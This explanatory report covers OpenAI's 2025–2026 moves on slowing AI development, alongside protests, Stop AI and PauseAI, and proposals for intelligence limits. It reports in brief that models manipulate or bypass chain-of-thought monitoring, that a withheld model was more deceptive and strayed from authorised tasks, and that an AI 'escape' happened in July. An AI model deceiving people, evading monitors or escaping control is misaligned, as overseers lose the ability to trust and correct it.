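On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. Someone had called 911 shortly before 11 a.m. about a man allegedly threatening to hurt people near the company's offices in Mission Bay. According to WIRED, the company linked the man to Stop AI in an internal message and warned that he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". It told staff to take off their badges when they left and avoid clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of the security team later wrote that there was no sign of an active threat. OpenAI did not give WIRED a statement before publication.

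The man was Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, which had been blockading OpenAI's doors. The group said it had expelled him that week, after he allegedly assaulted a member who refused him access to its money. It had also told the police that he might be dangerous and alerted security staff at the big AI companies, including OpenAI, although it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner was still missing the following April, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

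On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair, and threatened to burn the building down.

Stop AI and PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for a halt to dangerous frontier AI, condemned the attack and said the suspect had never belonged to either group. He had posted on both groups' public online forums. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him over two years, none with an explicit call to violence. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

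Goldman spoke to two researchers who disagree about how responsible such groups are for violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of both, argues that constant talk of extinction can radicalize young and anxious people even if nobody encourages violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the existence of these groups, and that ignoring people's concerns can make extremism worse.

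Weiss-Blatt may be right that frightening predictions about AI affect some people badly, but people need to hear them if they are true. Even if they are false, both activists and AI companies are spreading them. Altman has warned publicly that humanity could lose control of its future, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has said that AI could kill all humans.

### What employees asked for

Some of the pressure on OpenAI to slow down has come from inside the industry. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research that leads to better AI. It is unclear how many signers worked at OpenAI.

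This request is more modest than the walkout's. The employees wanted governments to have a way to slow AI down, which a government could agree to without stopping anything yet. But without such tools, a freeze covering more than one country would be very hard to enforce.

The criticism sharpened in September. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Employees of both companies then warned publicly of catastrophe, according to *OpenAI CEO详谈放慢AI发展脚步原因* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

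Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind" on the company's website. He wrote that no AI lab had solved alignment (getting an AI model to follow human intentions and values) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed. Outlook Business reports that he called for voluntary slowdowns and common safety standards.

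Pachocki was particularly worried about a safety method called chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning as they work on a problem, and developers check it for signs of bad behavior. OpenAI's tests indicate that models are getting better at manipulating this written reasoning and at solving problems without it, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. If that continues, developers will know less about what models are doing as the models become more capable.

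Pachocki did not want to stop, though. The best argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models was that people will need powerful AI to protect infrastructure and fight off rogue AI agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness".

The defense argument is a good objection to a freeze in one country, because an attacker with a newer foreign model could have an advantage over Americans limited to older ones. The argument is much weaker against a freeze that every country observes, since attackers would also be mostly limited to today's models.

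OpenAI published Pachocki's essay three days after it released GPT-6 Astra. In another post on the same day, the company reported that its research organization was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* presents these numbers as evidence against a slowdown at OpenAI. The company has also been pursuing recursive self-improvement, and Fortune (2026) reports that it acknowledged it does not yet know how to carry this out safely.

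### Altman's September statements

On September 11, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs. It had already paused some development by then, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which summarizes the Bloomberg story. The pause in training is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to a freeze, but its scope and length are unclear.

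The next day Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to improve their best models more slowly. Altman replied in a post, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

Altman explained his position in a longer post on September 14, much of which Kanchwala quotes in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He warned about loss of control, in remarks Irreplaceable later quoted, and also warned that a single person or company could use an extraordinarily powerful AI to force its worldview on everyone else. The second warning is similar to the complaint on the sign "We Didn't Elect Big Tech".

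But Altman rejected what the walkout would demand five weeks later. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," he wrote, adding that progress would continue to be rapid. Irreplaceable therefore used his warning to support a policy he had ruled out in the same post. That was not dishonest, since someone can accept a person's account of a danger and think his remedy is too weak. But a reader who saw only the quotation might have thought Altman was closer to the protesters than he was.

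The most concrete part of the post was about safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to do. Altman wrote that OpenAI now prepares one before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The companies' older safety policies had focused on the point when a finished model is released, which is too late to prevent accidents like the July escape.

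This is an improvement, but OpenAI writes the safety case, decides whether it is good enough, and wants the training run to go ahead. Nuclear plant operators have to submit similar documents to a regulator that can reject them.

Altman would welcome a federal law that set consistent safety requirements, but he didn't think companies had to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked for such an exemption so that companies could coordinate. Altman's position makes it harder for OpenAI to blame delay on the federal government.

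Altman wanted the government's help mainly with international coordination. Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026) reports that on November 14, about 150 people outside OpenAI's headquarters called for the presidents of the United States and China to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. One of them, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, pointed out that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would gain the lead, and if only the United States did, China would. Altman had not asked for a ban, but he and these protesters agreed that one country can't solve the problem alone.

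President Trump was not persuaded. On the day Altman published his long post, Trump compared people who warn that AI will destroy the world to those who had said the same about climate change.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, a safety chief at the company, said the model fell short in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble sticking to the tasks people had authorized.

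OpenAI gave up a release in a very competitive market, which is better evidence than any of the blog posts that it will make some sacrifices for safety. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company also wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

The delay was short, however. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited less than three months for a better model. Holding back a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally or training the next one, and the freeze demanded at the walkout would have applied to that work.

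OpenAI made progress on outside checks at about the same time. In mid-November it announced agreements to place assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire inside the company, as described in its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The announced terms don't give them the power to stop a training run.

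California law makes some of OpenAI's promises enforceable. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why, so the law does little to stop it from adopting weaker rules.

### A limit on how smart AI can get

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could be a problem, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". AI companies would agree on the limits and raise them as safety methods and human abilities improved.

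The proposal came six weeks after the rally, but there is no evidence that the rally caused it. In the week before the walkout, Altman had already presented three proposals for pacing AI to employees, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article's subtitle, "How Smart Is Too Smart?", suggests that one of them was a limit on intelligence.

A limit needs a way to measure how smart a model is. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word at a time (or one fragment of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then

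perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ... + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words each time. Lower perplexity is better. Calculating it takes little compute, and evaluators can compare models from different companies if they use the same text and units.

Perplexity is a strange measure for a limit relative to people, though. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than humans did. Those models were far less capable than people at almost everything else, so the limit can't be set at the human score. Someone would have to decide which perplexity is too low, with little help from that score.

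Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, raised other problems in December. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that the limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning. The last point is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

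Anthropic had gone further in one respect on the day of OpenAI's proposal. Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Two weeks is not long, but unlike Altman and Brockman's limits, Anthropic's rule doesn't depend on anyone else's agreement.

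### OpenAI's position compared with the freeze

| Proposal or action | Who decides | What stops | Who checks | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkout's freeze | The public and Congress | Development of more capable AI | Not stated | Yes, if Congress enacts it |
| Altman's September 14 post | OpenAI | Nothing outright, but some training runs need a safety case first | OpenAI; outside assessors since November | No |
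| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | One release | OpenAI, with its own tests | No |
| *Managing frontier AI risk* | OpenAI | Releases that don't meet its requirements | OpenAI | Mostly as company policy |
| Altman-Brockman proposal | AI companies, by agreement | Models above the current limit, until safeguards are adequate | Unclear | Only if the companies agree or a law requires it |

OpenAI and the protesters both think AI could escape human control, and both say a few companies shouldn't hold too much power over everyone else. But in nearly every row of the table, the companies make the decisions. A protester carrying the sign "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" could support every safety measure OpenAI has announced and still object that nobody outside the industry can make the company keep those measures in place.

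They also disagree about the default. A freeze would stop development until there were rules, whereas Altman and Brockman would let it continue up to a limit and then raise the limit. "We believe it is imperative to continue building smarter AI," they wrote in the same post. Landymore mocked Altman for worrying about the pace of AI as if someone else ran OpenAI.

That is a little unfair, because OpenAI can't slow its competitors by stopping alone. The conditional pause that Stop the AI Race demands was designed for this situation, since each lab would promise to stop if the others do. Altman's remark to employees about slowing down alongside other labs comes close to that promise, but he is not known to have made it.
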